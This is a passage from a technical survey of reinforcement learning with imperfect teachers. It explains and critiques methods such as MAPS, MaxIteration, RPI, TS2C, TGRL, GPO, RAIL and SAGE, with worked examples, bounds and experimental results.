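Liu and colleagues bound the number of visits needed to identify the best teacher in a state. Their bound for random sampling is about K times larger than their bound for MAPS, where K is the number of teachers. This comparison overstates the gain in some cases. If every other teacher is worse than the best by the same amount Δ, then by a simpler argument random sampling needs roughly KH²/Δ² visits, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is also what MAPS needs. MAPS saves visits when some teachers are clearly worse than others, because it can soon stop sampling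 them.

Liu and colleagues tested MAPS on four control tasks, with three teachers each and five random seeds. It outperformed MAMBA, reinforcement learning without teachers and the best teacher in every task except Walker-walk. In Cheetah-run, a running task, MAPS soon chose the good teacher most often, whereas MAMBA continued to use the good, mediocre and bad ones about equally. They suspect that in Walker-walk the teachers were so good that the data contained few of the states an unskilled policy reaches, which made the value estimates for those states inaccurate.

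A second version, MAPS-SE, also chooses when to hand over to a teacher. The learner keeps acting until it reaches a state where the value of the teacher that seems best is uncertain enough. MAPS-SE improved on MAPS in Cheetah-run, but the uncertainty threshold needs careful tuning because the teachers never take over if it is too high and take over immediately if it is too low. Neither version would help in the corridor, where the baseline is zero even with perfect estimates.

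### Building a max-following policy one step at a time

MAMBA and MAPS work only if the learner can represent a good policy and its updates are accurate enough to find it. *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (Hussing, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) avoids these requirements by aiming for max-following. Its algorithm, MaxIteration, learns when each teacher should act instead of training a separate policy, so it still needs the teachers at test time.

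The algorithm first estimates every teacher's value in the starting states and uses the estimates to choose which teacher acts in each state at step 0. It then follows those choices for one step to see which states come next, and estimates the teachers' values there to choose which teacher acts at step 1. It repeats this until the episode ends. For K teachers and H steps, this takes on the order of HK value estimates, or about 2,000 for four teachers and 500 steps. The number of states does not matter as long as a regression method can fit the values.

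However, bringing the loss down to ε requires accurate estimates. Their mean squared error must be of order ε³/(KH⁴), so doubling the episode length H makes the permitted error 16 times smaller. An approximate max-following policy is one that, in each state, follows a teacher whose value is close to the highest. Hussing and colleagues prove that MaxIteration does nearly as well as the worst such policy, which itself does nearly as well as the best single teacher.

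A max-following policy can do far better than any single teacher. In one of the paper's examples, a teacher that always goes left and one that always goes right each earn at most 2, however long the episode is, while every approximate max-following policy earns a reward at every step. In another example, all the teachers have zero value at the start, so the outcome depends on how the policy breaks the tie, as it does in the corridor. The worst way of breaking it earns nothing, which makes the guarantee empty.

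Step-by-step estimation is impractical for language models because every token is a step. *Collab* (2025) switches among several language models at each token to maximise a target reward. Finding the best sequence of switches by dynamic programming is infeasible at that scale, so *Collab* uses a greedy rule, which the paper calls a "crude proxy".

Hussing and colleagues tested a simplified MaxIteration on a simulated robot arm, with new value estimates after every few steps instead of every step. They divided 16 tasks into pairs, trained a teacher for each task, and gave each pair of teachers a new task that recombined parts of the old ones. For example, one teacher could put a box in a bin, the other could push a plate, and the new task was to push the box. MaxIteration always did at least as well as the better teacher, and it solved some tasks that neither teacher could. In other tasks,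 the return rose but the arm still failed. MaxIteration also improved the return more than fine-tuning the better teacher on the same number of episodes, although Hussing and colleagues expect fine-tuning to do better with much more data.

MAPS did not earn a meaningful return on these tasks, even after some tuning. On the control tasks from the MAPS paper, MaxIteration only matched the best teacher. The three teachers there were snapshots from a single training run, and the latest was generally the best in every state, so max-following had no complementary strengths to combine.

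## Robust Policy Improvement: learning where no teacher helps

MAMBA, MAPS and MaxIteration all use the best teacher in each state as their benchmark, but even that teacher may be poor. Hussing and colleagues describe a state from which only one of three teachers gets any reward. An agent that follows this teacher gets a single tiny reward, while the optimal policy gets a total of H − 2 in an episode of H steps.

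Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023), who also developed MAPS, propose a remedy in *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement*. Their algorithm, Robust Policy Improvement (RPI), adds the learner itself to the set of teachers. The learner imitates a teacher only in states where that teacher seems to do better than it does, and learns from reward elsewhere.

### How a weaker teacher holds a learner back

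Suppose a learner must go left or right and receives its reward at the end of the episode. After a left move, the learner would earn 0.9 by itself, but the best teacher would earn 0.3. After a right move, both would earn 0.5. The best teacher goes right, so the max-aggregated baseline at the start is 0.5. With λ = 0, MAMBA gives the left move an advantage of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and the right move an advantage of 0, so it trains the learner to avoid going left, even though left is the learner's best action.

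Setting λ to 1 would solve this problem, because MAMBA would then count the learner's own rewards to the end of the episode. But it would also lose most of the teachers' help in every other state, and the user has to choose a fixed λ before training starts.

RPI changes the baseline instead. It uses the highest value in the extended set, which contains the K teachers and the learner's current policy π:

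f⁺(s) = max(V¹(s), …, Vᴷ(s), V^π(s))

If the learner in the example goes left half the time, its value at the start is 0.7, which is now the baseline. The advantage is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 for the left move and −0.2 for the right, so the learner goes left more often.

Language models can outgrow their teachers in the same way. *RetireOPD* (2026) examines a model acting in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. In one successful attempt, the teacher gave a very low score to an effective action the learner took. Further training to match the teacher would have conflicted with the reward, so the method withdraws the teacher once the learner is competent.

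Liu and colleagues adapt MAMBA's guarantee to the new baseline. The bound keeps its form, but its first term becomes the value of f⁺ at an earlier round m. They conclude that the bound is never weaker than MAMBA's, because f⁺ is never lower than the best teacher's value. But they compare only the first terms of the two bounds. The gain from looking one step ahead depends on the baseline too, and may shrink as the baseline rises. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the learner will have improved by round m. If the learner hasn't improved, the baseline is no higher than MAMBA's.

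### Deciding whose estimate to trust

Like MAMBA, RPI estimates these values from random handovers, but its learner hands over to the policy with the highest score in the current state, which may be the learner's own.

Five networks estimate each policy's value. The mean of their estimates is V̂, and the standard deviation σ measures the uncertainty. A teacher's score is V̂ + σ, as in MAPS, but the learner's score is V̂ − σ. Suppose the estimates in some state are 0.5 ± 0.2 for a teacher and 0.6 ± 0.15 for the learner. The scores are 0.70 and 0.45, so the teacher takes over although its mean is lower. If more data reduce both uncertainties to 0.03, the scores become 0.53 and 0.57, and the learner has control.

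Because of this asymmetry, RPI keeps trying the teachers until there is fairly strong evidence that the learner is better. A needless trial uses up part of an episode, but if RPI stopped trying a good teacher too early, it might never collect the data that would correct the mistake. The learner needs no bonus for uncertainty because every round produces new data about it.

RPI uses these scores only to choose which policy takes over. To calculate f⁺ for training, it compares the means, which favours overestimates, as in MAMBA. Therefore, if the policy with the highest mean has a σ above a threshold (0.5 in most experiments), RPI uses the learner's own estimated value as the baseline in that state.

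At the start of training, the teachers usually have the highest values, so the learner imitates them. As the learner improves, f⁺ becomes the learner's own value in more and more states. Once this is true in every state, r + f⁺(s′) − f⁺(s) is the ordinary advantage, and RPI becomes a standard actor-critic method. Liu and colleagues observed this shift in Pendulum, where RPI imitated only the teachers at first and later relied mostly on the learner. Without teachers, RPI is pure reinforcement learning from the first step, and in a test of this case it did about as well as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the standard algorithm it builds on.

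### How value spreads back through the corridor

In the corridor, MAMBA's baseline is zero in states 0 to 2, because neither teacher alone would reach the goal from there. Suppose RPI has exact values throughout, uses λ = 0, and starts with a learner that stands still. Its baseline is then the same as MAMBA's. In states 3 to 5, the learner copies B, since any other action has a negative advantage. In state 2, moving right has an advantage of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so the learner moves right.

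The learner can now get from state 2 to the goal by itself, so state 2 has a value of 0.729 under the learner's policy. In the next round, moving right in state 1 therefore has an advantage of 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656. One round later, moving right in state 0 has an advantage of 0.9 × 0.656 = 0.590.

| f⁺ in state | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
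| After round 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| After round 2 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| After round 3 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

After three rounds, the learner follows the best route. Value spreads back only because the learner has also learned B's half of the corridor. If it moved right in state 2 but stood still in state 3, its own value in state 2 would be zero, and so would f⁺.

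When values are estimated, the learner must also visit these states before it can learn about them. A learner that moves left or right with equal probability needs 12 steps on average to get from state 0 to state 3, where B can take over, compared with 42 steps to the goal. If each half of the corridor had 50 states, the averages would be 2,550 and 10,100. So Teacher B cuts the random search by about three quarters. Teacher A doesn't shorten it, although A can reach state 3, because A's value is zero and RPI doesn't train the learner to copy actions.

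### Results on eight tasks

Liu and colleagues tested RPI on eight simulated tasks. Four were control problems: Cheetah-run, CartPole-swingup, Pendulum-swingup and Walker-walk. In the other four, a robot arm closed a window, pressed a button, opened a tap or closed a drawer. Each task had three teachers, which were snapshots of networks at different stages of training. There were five baselines:

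- PPO, which uses no teachers.
- Max-Aggregation, which is MAMBA with λ = 0 and therefore only imitates.
- A version of LOKI, which imitates for the first half of training and then switches to reinforcement learning.
- MAMBA.
- MAPS.

In the main comparison, with five trials per method, RPI had the highest return on all eight tasks. In additional tests on the robot-arm tasks with dense rewards, RPI did not come first at pressing the button.

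Plain reinforcement learning overtook the imitation methods late in training on most tasks with dense rewards. Imitation did better when reward was sparse, as in Pendulum, where the agent earns a reward only while the pole is nearly upright. The imitation methods learned such tasks much faster than PPO but soon stopped improving. When the arm received a reward only for success and had a good teacher, RPI, MAPS and MAMBA each scored about three times as much as PPO at pressing the button. With a poor teacher, RPI beat MAPS and MAMBA at opening the tap, and beat MAPS, MAMBA and PPO at closing the window.

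The comparison put MAPS at some disadvantage, because its learner normally also receives recordings of the teachers. Liu and colleagues added these recordings back, which gave MAPS about twice as much data as RPI. With the recordings, MAPS doubled its return in Cheetah-run and Pendulum. It clearly beat RPI in Pendulum and roughly matched it in Cheetah-run, but remained well behind in the other two control tasks.

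On CartPole, RPI reached a return of 645 with all three teachers and less than 600 with any one of them alone. This is weak evidence that it combined their strengths. Another table lists the CartPole result as 670 ± 110, so random variation could explain the difference.

A more skilled teacher can also be less useful. In Cheetah-run, RPI learned more from a mediocre teacher than from a nearly optimal one. Liu and colleagues suspect that the data covered few of the states that a beginner reaches, as in MAPS's weak result on Walker-walk.

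### How much depends on the confidence settings

RPI's total return over four tasks was 40% higher when it used confidence bounds to choose which policy takes over than when it used only the means (1,418 against 1,014), but CartPole accounts for 78% of the difference. The gain was 89% on CartPole, 17% on Walker-walk, 11% on Cheetah-run and 1% on Pendulum.

The threshold for trusting an estimate mattered even more. The table gives the return after 100 rounds of training:

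| Threshold | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-run | 253 | 291 | 251 | 53 | 81 |
| Walker-walk | 329 | 402 | 253 | 32 | 38 |
| Pendulum | 34 | 38 | 46 | 54 | 52 |
| CartPole | 446 | 670 | 395 | 302 | 303 |

With a threshold of 0, RPI in effect ignores the teachers, because the five networks never agree exactly. With a threshold of 3 or more, it accepts much less certain estimates, and it did far worse than with a threshold of 0 on three of the four tasks. The exception was Pendulum, perhaps because its reward is sparse and a learner without guidance has little to learn from. Even a threshold of 1 was worse than 0 on Walker-walk and CartPole.

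RPI's protection against poor teachers therefore depends on choosing the threshold well. A value of 0.5 may not suit other tasks, because the uncertainty is in the same units as the return and so grows with the size of the rewards. Liu and colleagues advise users to run each teacher first, measure how much the value estimates vary, and start with a cautious setting.

### When nobody reaches the reward

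RPI can learn a part of the task that no teacher knows, but only if the learner sometimes reaches a reward or a state from which a teacher can obtain a reward. Otherwise every value in the extended set is zero and no action has an advantage over another. AC-Teach learned to place a cube without the place controller, but the reward in that task rose with every movement towards the target. If the only reward were for delivery and the only teacher were the pick controller, RPI would have to discover the whole delivery by chance.

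A more recent method can use a teacher that never succeeds. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides each episode into blocks of, for example, 100 steps and randomly picks the teacher or the learner to control each one. The learner trains on reward in its own blocks and copies the teacher's actions in the others.

The expert's share of the blocks starts at one half, and the algorithm adjusts it in proportion to

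average of [Q(s, expert) − Q(s, learner)] − cσ,

where each Q is the expected return if that policy controls the next block, σ is the spread of the blocks' estimated advantages, and c = 0.3. The last term is a price for using the expert. Without it, an expert that the learner had merely equalled could stay in control, and this happened on 13 of 25 control tasks. With the price, the share falls to zero as the learner improves. In one experiment the expert was a planner with a model of the task. Its share reached zero after 9.8 million steps when the model was exact, but after only 2.2 million when the model was badly wrong.

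The hardest test was a slippery frozen lake with holes in a third of its cells, where the only reward was for reaching the far end. The expert planned the shortest route but ignored the slipping, so it always fell into a hole. The table shows how often each learner reached the goal after training:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| PPO without the expert | 0% |
| Cloning the expert, then PPO | 0% |
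| Kickstarting, which adds a penalty for differing from the expert | 4% |
| Jump-start method | 28% |
| Affinita and colleagues | 98.5% |

Affinita and colleagues' learner kept the expert's general route but learned to avoid the holes. They consider RPI the closest earlier imitation method to theirs, but they did not test it. RPI would probably have failed on the lake. PPO's learner never left the start, where the expert's value was zero, so RPI's baseline would have been flat there. Copying helps because it takes the learner along a useful route before either the learner or the expert has earned a reward. In the corridor, copying A could take a learner to state 3.

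Across the 25 control tasks, the method needed a median of 2.55 times fewer steps than PPO to reach a set standard. It did less well in a grid world called LavaCrossing, where the expert earned only 15% of the attainable return. There it finished with a return of 0.42, compared with 0.64 for a version that withdrew the expert on a fixed schedule. The method also handles only one expert and gives it the same share in every state, so it could not assign A to one half of the corridor and B to the other. Affinita and colleagues leave using several experts to future work.

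This method also needs an occasional success before reward can correct the expert's mistakes. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) measured how much a teacher can help a language model by replacing one step of its reasoning. The replacement helped more in failed attempts than in successful ones, and most on problems of intermediate difficulty. When all five of the model's attempts at a problem had failed, correcting one step was often not enough, because an attempt could contain several other errors.

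## One flawed teacher: driving takeovers and hidden information

Affinita and colleagues give the teacher control of blocks of steps chosen at random, so the learner may be in control just when it is about to crash. In driving, it makes more sense for the teacher to take over when the learner is about to make a serious mistake. But a mediocre teacher may treat any action that differs from its own as a mistake. An excellent teacher can also hold the learner back if its skill depends on information the learner doesn't have.

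### Taking over when the actions differ

*Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) studies a simulated car controlled by a teacher and a learner. Both propose an action at every step, and a rule decides which one the car executes. Under an action-based rule, the teacher takes over whenever the learner's action differs too much from its own. An earlier method, EGPO, uses such a rule, replacing any action the teacher would be unlikely to choose.

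Suppose the car is behind a slow vehicle. The learner chooses to overtake, but the cautious teacher would stay behind. Their actions differ, so the teacher takes over, and the same thing happens at the next step. The car never overtakes, so the learner never observes the reward for overtaking.

Xue and colleagues' own method, TS2C (Teacher-Student Shared Control), uses a value-based rule instead. The teacher takes over only if

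V^T(s) − E[Q^T(s, a)] > ε,

where V^T and Q^T are the teacher's value functions and the average is over the learner's possible actions a. The left side is the expected loss if the learner acts for one step and the teacher drives from then on. If that loss is at most ε, the learner may do as it likes, however odd its action looks to the teacher.

### A band around the teacher's return, or only a floor

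The two rules have different guarantees. Let J(shared) be the expected return while the two policies share control, J(teacher) the return if the teacher always drives, and β the teacher's share of control. With action-based takeovers,

|J(shared) − J(teacher)| ≤ √2 · (1 − β) · R_max · √κ / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest reward for a single step and κ is the largest divergence between the two policies that the rule tolerates. (Xue and colleagues write κ as H − ε, where H is the entropy, or randomness, of the teacher's policy, but by their own definitions H should have a minus sign.) With value-based takeovers,

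J(shared) ≥ J(teacher) − (1 − β) · ε / (1 − γ).

The first bound limits how far the return can fall below or rise above the teacher's. The learner keeps control only where it acts much as the teacher would, and policies that act alike earn similar returns, so a poor teacher keeps the return low.

Like MAMBA's guarantee, the second bound follows from the performance difference lemma. Under the teacher's value function, the teacher's actions have an average advantage of zero, and each of the learner's actions has an advantage of at least −ε. The discounted sum of advantages is therefore at least −ε/(1 − γ), with no upper limit.

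Both bounds are loose in practice. Xue and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and ε = 1.2, so the floor can be as much as 120 below the teacher's return, although the reward for reaching the destination is only 20. The first bound is even looser: if the learner drives nearly all the time and rewards are never negative, it excludes any outcome only when κ is below about 0.00005. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that action-based takeovers hold learners back in realistic cases, and the overtaking example and the experiments are better evidence that they do.

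A similar bound covers crashes. If each crash subtracts η from the reward, the expected number of crashes during training (with later ones discounted) exceeds the teacher's by at most

[(1 − β) · ε / (1 − γ) + J(shared) − J(teacher)] / η.

The better the learner drives by the ordinary reward, the more extra crashes this bound allows.

### Why the rule may still stop a good plan

Like MAMBA with λ = 0, the value-based rule judges each action as if the teacher took over straight afterwards. It can therefore undervalue a plan that needs several unusual steps, because the teacher would abandon the plan halfway. For example, suppose overtaking takes three steps, and ignore discounting and the rewards along the way:

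| Position of the car | Behind | Pulled out | Alongside | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return if the teacher drives from here | 10 | 9 | 7.5 | 14 |
| Loss from the step that leads here | – | 1 | 1.5 | −6.5 |

With ε = 1.2, the learner may pull out. When it tries to draw alongside, the teacher takes over, because a cautious driver in that position would brake hard and drop back. The learner never reaches the position ahead, where even the teacher would earn more. RPI would avoid this error once the learner could finish the manoeuvre, because RPI's baseline includes the learner's own value.

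The outcome depends on how the loss is spread over the steps. If the same manoeuvre took six steps and none of them lost more than 1.2, the learner could complete it. This may be why overtaking succeeded in the simulator, where each action changes the car's position only slightly. But the rule would also allow a long series of harmful steps that each lose 1.

Two other parts of TS2C can discourage new plans. It estimates the teacher's values with ten neural networks trained on 50,000 steps of the teacher driving with some added noise. The teacher also takes over when these networks disagree too much, which is likely when the learner tries a manoeuvre that the teacher never attempts. TS2C also subtracts 1 from the learner's reward in the step before each takeover, which gives the learner a reason to avoid plans that the teacher interrupts.

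The penalty is useful because the learner must eventually drive alone, and frequent takeovers would fill its training data with situations it would not reach by itself. Xue and colleagues prove that this mismatch is at most proportional to β, and they set the thresholds so that the teacher controlled less than 5% of steps on average.

### Driving with good, mediocre and poor teachers

Xue and colleagues trained learners on 100 road scenes in the MetaDrive simulator and tested them on 50 new ones. The teachers were three snapshots from a single training run, with high, medium and low performance. TS2C converged within 200,000 steps with each teacher, and its final performance hardly depended on which teacher it had. EGPO did much worse with the medium and low teachers, as did Importance Advising, in which the teacher takes over when its possible actions differ widely in value. TS2C also had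 fewer crashes and lane departures during training than either method. With the medium teacher, it outperformed two standard reinforcement learning algorithms that had no teacher.

These methods differ in more than their takeover rules, so the most direct test of the rules is an ablation. When Xue and colleagues replaced TS2C's takeover rule with an action-based one and left the rest unchanged, it performed poorly.

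Action-based takeovers can still work when the teacher is nearly right. EGPO was the best method at balancing a pendulum, where an action is a single number and the best choice is close to the teacher's. It did poorly with two simulated walking robots, whose best actions are further from the teacher's. EGPO also did very badly with a driving teacher that rarely varied its actions, because it then treated almost anything the learner did as wrong. TS2C, which doesn't use the teacher's action probabilities, was unaffected.

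The driving results are mostly learning curves from four random seeds. *Knowledge Transfer from Simple to Complex* (2024) gives figures from a separate driving test:

| Method | Success rate | Average return | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no teacher | 26.5% | 160 | 17.7 m/s |
| TS2C | 93.0% | 141 | 15.1 m/s |
| S2CD, the method proposed there | 94.7% | 283 | not compared here |

TS2C's learner nearly always reached its destination, but it drove slowly and earned less reward than a learner that usually failed. Value-based takeovers can apparently produce a driver that is safe but still cautious, although the comparison comes from a paper that proposes a competing method.

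*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) instead controls the takeover rate directly, adjusting the interventions of a teacher from a different traffic setting towards a chosen reference rate. The teacher took over much less often than EGPO's did. In medium traffic, the teacher crashed less than an untrained learner, so its help was most useful early in training.

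### A teacher that never has to look

TS2C's teacher can choose wrong actions, but even a teacher that always chooses correctly can mislead the learner if it has information the learner lacks. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) illustrates this with two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Opening the safe door earns a reward of 1, and opening the other earns 0. The agent can first listen to find out where the tiger is, which reduces its reward by 0.1. The teacher already knows, so it opens the safe door at once and earns 1. The learner's best policy is to listen and then open the safe door, which earns 0.9.

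Before it listens, the learner always sees the same two closed doors. In half the recordings the teacher opens the left door, and in the other half the right. If the learner opens the left door with probability p, its average loss under behaviour cloning is

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p).

This loss is lowest at p = ½, where it equals 0.69, and more data cannot reduce it. The learner copies the teacher in never listening, so it opens a door at random and earns 0.5.

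As in Weihs and colleagues' corridor, the learner has copied an average of the teacher's actions. *TGRL* (Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues, 2023) restates this as a general result about imitation. One consistent teacher therefore has the same effect on the learner as two contradictory teachers who take turns at random.

Copying the teacher's average behavior can be a bad choice even when the agent has no way to gather information. In another version of the problem, the agent cannot listen, and the left door gives a reward of 2 when it is safe, while the right door still gives 1. Copying the average means opening each door half the time, for an expected reward of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75. Always opening the left door gives an expected reward of 1. The learner cannot discover this from the recordings, because they show which door was safe but not the reward for opening it.

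A similar gap occurs in models that answer questions about images. In *Look Before You LEAP* (2026), the teacher is a copy of the learner that receives a close-up of the relevant part of the image. The learner must determine when it needs a closer look and where, then answer the question, but the teacher supervises only the answer. The close-up comes from the learner's own image, so the learner could get the same view by looking closely at the right part.

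### Comparing with a learner that has no teacher

If reward is available, the learner can discover for itself how useful it is to listen to the teacher. It then has to decide how much to trust the teacher. Weihs and colleagues propose trusting the teacher less in states where a pure imitator fails to match the teacher's actions. Shenfeld and colleagues show how this can fail in a maze. The goal and a trap lie on opposite branches of a fork, and a button before the fork reveals which is which. The teacher walks past the button. The learner can copy it perfectly until the fork, so the method detects a problem only after the learner has passed the button.

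TGRL (Teacher Guided Reinforcement Learning) asks a simpler question, which is whether the teacher is improving the learner's reward at all. It trains a main learner on both reward and agreement with the teacher, and an auxiliary learner on reward alone. The main learner maximises

task reward + α/(1 + λ) × agreement with the teacher,

where α is the largest weight that the teacher can have. After each round, TGRL updates λ:

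λ ← λ − μ · [J(main) − J(auxiliary)].

J counts only the task reward, μ is a step size, and λ cannot fall below zero. Suppose α = 1, λ = 1 and μ = 1, so the teacher's weight is 0.50. If the main learner's J is 0.2 higher than the auxiliary learner's, λ falls to 0.8 and the weight rises to 0.56. If it is 0.2 lower, λ rises to 1.2 and the weight falls to 0.45. The rule comes from a constrained optimisation problem in which the main learner must do at least as well as the auxiliary one.

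Each learner collects half of the data, and both train on all of it. Shenfeld says in MIT EECS's *A more effective way to train machines for uncertain, real-world situations* that it took the team some time to realise the two should not train independently. If the auxiliary learner had only its own data, it might never find a reward in a hard task. The main learner would then look good by comparison even if it had merely copied a poor teacher.

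The hardest test used a simulated robot hand that had to turn a pen to a target angle by touch. The teacher also knew the pen's position and movement. The success rates over 1,000 random starts and targets were:

| Reward alone | Imitation alone | TGRL | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 54% | 73% | 78% |

TGRL closed most of the gap between imitation and the teacher. Its changing weight also worked better than any fixed weight that Shenfeld and colleagues tried. The teacher mattered most early in training and less as the learner improved.

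They also deliberately weakened the teachers. In the maze with the button, TGRL's learner succeeded every time, even when its teacher succeeded only 40% of the time. In Lava Crossing, where an agent that sees only nearby cells must cross a grid of lava, the learner's success rate was 97% with an 80% teacher and 65% with a 40% teacher. Learning from reward alone gave 0% there, so even the weaker teacher helped.

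COSIL, an earlier method, instead keeps the learner at a fixed distance from the teacher. It matched TGRL on three of four tasks, but only with the best of eight settings for each task. Its average over all eight was much lower. TGRL used the same settings throughout.

However, TGRL uses a single weight for all states, so in the maze it cannot ignore the teacher before the button and follow it afterwards, when the learner also knows where the goal is. Shenfeld and colleagues leave a state-dependent weight to future work. They also warn that if the best policy is very different from the teacher's, a learner may have to get worse before it gets better, so it can remain stuck close to imitating the teacher.

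When a teacher is impossible to imitate, TGRL may gain nothing from it. Li and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot. The teacher had complete information, while the learner received noisy observations without velocities. TGRL and the method of Weihs and colleagues both performed about as well as the reinforcement learning algorithms they build on, so they avoided the harm of copying the teacher but did not benefit from its extra information.

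### Changing the teacher instead

Engineers often train the teacher themselves, in a simulator that reveals the full state, so they can train it to behave in ways the learner can copy. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing and colleagues, 2024) subtracts a penalty from the teacher's reward wherever the learner would act differently. In one test, the learner could not tell safe cells from lava in a maze. A teacher trained without the penalty took the short route through the maze, while a teacher trained with it took a path around the maze that the learner could follow.

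They also trained a drone to avoid pillars. The teacher knew where the pillars were, while the learner had only a forward-facing camera. Ordinary teachers succeeded more than 98% of the time, but learners trained from them succeeded only 5% of the time with behaviour cloning and 8% with DAgger. With the penalty, the teacher learned to point the camera in the direction of flight, and the learner reached 46%. Most of that improvement came from another part of the method, sharing the final layer between the two policies, which reached 38% without the penalty. The results varied considerably, and there were only three training runs.

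Guided Policy Optimization (GPO), Li and colleagues' method, trains the teacher and the learner together from the start. Each round has four steps:

1. The teacher acts and collects data.
2. The teacher improves its policy slightly, using reward and the full state.
3. The learner imitates the improved teacher.
4. The teacher returns to the learner's policy, so that it again acts identically in states that look the same to the learner.

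The version with unequal doors shows why this works. Suppose both policies open the left door half the time. The left door gives twice the reward when it is safe, so the teacher changes its policy more in that case. It might raise its probability of going left from 0.50 to 0.60 when the left door is safe, and lower it to 0.45 when the right door is. The learner copies the average, 0.525, and the teacher returns to 0.525 in both cases before the next round. Over many rounds, the learner comes to open the left door every time. A fully trained teacher would have reached probabilities of 1 and 0, and the average would have stayed at 0.5.

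The learner can discover listening in the same way. Opening the left door gives a reward of 1 or 0, depending on where the tiger is, for an average of 0.5. Listening and then opening the safe door gives 0.9 in both cases. Listening therefore gains the most once the learner averages the teacher's changes.

Li and colleagues prove that with exact versions of these steps, the learner's update is the same as a standard reinforcement learning update. The learner can therefore do as well as if it were trained directly on reward, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will do better. In practice, the method helps because the teacher handles the noisy reward signal with full information, which leaves the learner an easier supervised problem.

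In practice, the teacher stays slightly ahead of the learner instead of going all the way back to the learner's level, and the learner may also train on reward. Li and colleagues tested GPO on 28 control tasks with missing velocities and different amounts of noise. The two main versions of GPO generally did best. Methods with a separately trained teacher did well on only two of the seven robots, and they got worse quickly as the noise increased.

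In the control tasks, GPO with imitation alone did worse than a simpler method that trains the learner on reward and uses the full state only to estimate values. The additional training on reward was therefore important in these tasks. Imitation contributed more in 15 tasks that mainly test memory, such as recalling cards. GPO usually did best there too, but it did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on a hard counting task. In that task, the learner's memory could not hold everything it needed, and the teacher had moved too far ahead for the learner to catch up.

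Mammadov and colleagues propose RAIL, a method that hides the private information from the teacher. Two neural networks, called encoders, convert the teacher's and the learner's observations into codes. Training makes the two codes for the same moment similar and the codes for different moments distinct. Information that only the teacher has doesn't help match the codes, so it tends to disappear from them. A single policy learns from reward using the teacher's codes, and after training it runs on the learner's codes.

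In the Corners task, for example, the agent must reach one of four corners, and only the teacher's observations show which one. If the code leaves out the correct corner, the teacher has to search for it, and the learner can perform the same search. The table gives the learner's results on four tasks. The first three columns are success rates (for CollectHealth, the share of health boxes collected), and the last is the return on a task where a robot runs and the learner sees only half of the image.

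| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% | −268 |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% | −484 |
| COSIL | 28% | 0% | 8% | −308 |
| Messikommer and colleagues | 37% | 74% | 49% | 721 |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% | 2,510 |
| Reward alone | 100% | 100% | 78% | 1,824 |

The last row shows how much harm an excellent teacher can do, an effect called negative transfer. In Corners and TunnelVision, the teachers nearly always succeeded and a learner without a teacher solved the task completely, but every method except RAIL ended well below that. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the learners the same information as the teachers, the four methods other than RAIL matched or nearly matched their teachers, so the information gap was the main cause of the failures.

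RAIL works only if training on reward cannot change the encoders. In a version without this restriction, the teacher still solved Corners every time, but the learner's success rate fell to 28% because training on reward had led the encoder to put the target back into the code. With the restriction, a separate network trying to read the target corner from the teacher's code was right 25.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The same network could read the agent's position, which both the teacher and the learner can see, without error.

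Mammadov and colleagues give no formal guarantee that the learner can always reproduce the teacher's policy. RAIL also needs matching observations from the teacher and the learner, which are easy to get in a simulator but may not exist elsewhere. Like GPO, it requires a teacher that engineers can train from scratch. TGRL is more practical when the teacher is a person or a finished model because it only queries the teacher, but it still requires a task reward.

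## SAGE: a vision-language model as an unreliable teacher

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. Unlike the teachers in GPO and RAIL, it is already trained, and it can suggest actions in tasks it has never practised. But it makes a poor controller because every decision requires a slow and costly call, it does not learn from the results, and it may misread the same kind of image every time. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (Bonetta, Merler and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model only as a temporary teacher. Its method, SAGE, trains a small neural network that queries the large model when its own choice of action is uncertain and acts alone after training.

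### When the learner queries the teacher

The learner's policy gives each action a probability. SAGE measures how spread out these probabilities are by their entropy, divided by the highest value it could have:

Ĥ(s) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s) / log |A|,

where |A| is the number of actions. Ĥ is 1 when all actions are equally likely and 0 when the learner is certain. If Ĥ is above a threshold ν, the teacher chooses the action and the agent executes it. Otherwise, the learner chooses.

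Bonetta and colleagues set ν to 0.75 in five of their seven tasks and to 0.25 in the other two. If the learner favours one of four actions and the other three are equally likely, it stops querying once the favourite's probability reaches about 65% at ν = 0.75, or about 93% at ν = 0.25.

SAGE also stores the teacher's answers and reuses them when the learner is again unsure in the same state. This reduces calls to the teacher, but it repeats any wrong answer.

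### Two kinds of step, two kinds of training

SAGE builds on PPO, which assumes that the learner's own policy chose the actions. PPO also limits how much each round of updates can change an action's probability. With the settings used here, it stops raising a successful action's probability once it has risen by 20%. If the teacher chose an action that the learner gave a 1% probability, PPO would stop at about 1.2%, however well the action had worked.

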